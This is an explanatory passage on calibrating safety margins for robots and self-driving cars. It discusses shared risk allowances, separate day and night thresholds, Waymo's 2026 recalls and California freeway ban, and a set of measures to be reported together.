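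A shared allowance needs accurate estimates of small risks, because a robot that wrongly rates the risk from one object at 0.001% can take more risk around other objects than the allowance permits. It should also cover only harms of similar severity, so that the robot can't use the allowance for bumping chairs to pass close to a child. A robot that replans ten times a second also has to subtract the risk it has already taken, because the total has no limit if each new plan starts with a fresh 1%.

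### Calibration for the present conditions

A single safety margin for all conditions is too cautious in some and too risky in others. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds, and 95% of its predictions are within 0.5 m by day and within 1.5 m at night. If it uses one radius and has to be safe at night, that radius must be 1.5 m, so by day the robot avoids nine times the necessary area around each predicted position. If the engineer calibrates mostly on daytime recordings, the radius will be too small at night. Calibrating separately for day and night lets the robot use 0.5 m by day and 1.5 m at night.

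Matching data can help in training too. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned their exploring robot's model on 300 of their 500 questions about simulated homes, and its success rate on the other 200 rose from 56% to 68%. This is a gain in accuracy rather than calibration, but a more accurate model tends to produce smaller prediction sets.

Separate thresholds are hard to set for rare conditions. Each threshold with a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration cases, so 20 combinations of place, light and weather need at least 1,980. An engineer may never collect 99 examples of a flooded road at night. The robot also has to recognise which conditions it is in, or it will apply a daytime threshold in the dark. If it isn't sure, it should use the most cautious threshold that might apply. If it has no suitable data for some conditions, it should stay out of them or ask for help.

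### Too little caution on the road

Waymo's robotaxi recall in May 2026 shows the danger of too little caution in unusual conditions. NHTSA's recall notice, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 driving systems that could slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads, which can make a car lose control. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

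According to Potter, the June recall came after cars had entered closed freeway construction zones more than a dozen times. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and it resumed them later in the year. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) describes the planned remedy as software that detects when a car is in such a zone and avoids entering one.

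The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had continued despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The order applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, MyNewsLA reported in *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

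Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway rides elsewhere, halting them in all five areas where it had offered them, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Rides on ordinary streets continued. Before the cars return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

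On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, which it planned to address with a software update. Hogan argues that these cases are hard because police officers can replace the normal rules of the road with their own instructions. A human driver who has never seen a rolling road block will usually slow down and stay behind the patrol car.

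None of these sources attributes the failures to efforts to make the cars stop less often. The recall notices describe what the software could do but don't explain why. The planned remedy for construction zones suggests that the cars had trouble recognising them. If so, a stricter threshold might not have helped much, because a car can't be cautious about a closure it doesn't detect.

Tighter weather limits and a pause on freeway driving were temporary remedies that added caution only where the cars had failed. The cars could still drive on city streets in good weather, where a general increase in caution would have caused more needless stops, including in front of ambulances.

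### Measures to report together

A company can improve almost any single measure of caution by making another worse. To judge whether a change helped overall, outsiders need at least five measures for the same robots, period and conditions.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Injuries, damage, near misses and delays to emergency crews, by severity | A robot that hardly moves does well |
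| Needless stops | Stops without a real hazard, with their place and length | A robot that ignores hazards does well |
| Help rate | Questions per task, including repeats | It falls if the robot guesses |
| Waiting time | Time until a useful answer, including the longest waits | A short average can hide a blackout |
| Accuracy of human answers | Right answers to test questions, with hazards counted separately | Approving everything looks accurate if hazards are rare |

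In the kitchen example, a company that reported only the help rate would say that a second look cut questions by 70%, but would leave out the three knives in the drawer. If it reported only harm, the second look would seem to make things worse, even though having fewer questions may let people answer the remaining ones more carefully.

Some of these measures are becoming part of regulation. California's new rules broaden data reporting and set new standards for remote operations staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They also let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The 30-second limit on answering those officials' calls doesn't apply when a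 car is waiting for an answer to its own question.
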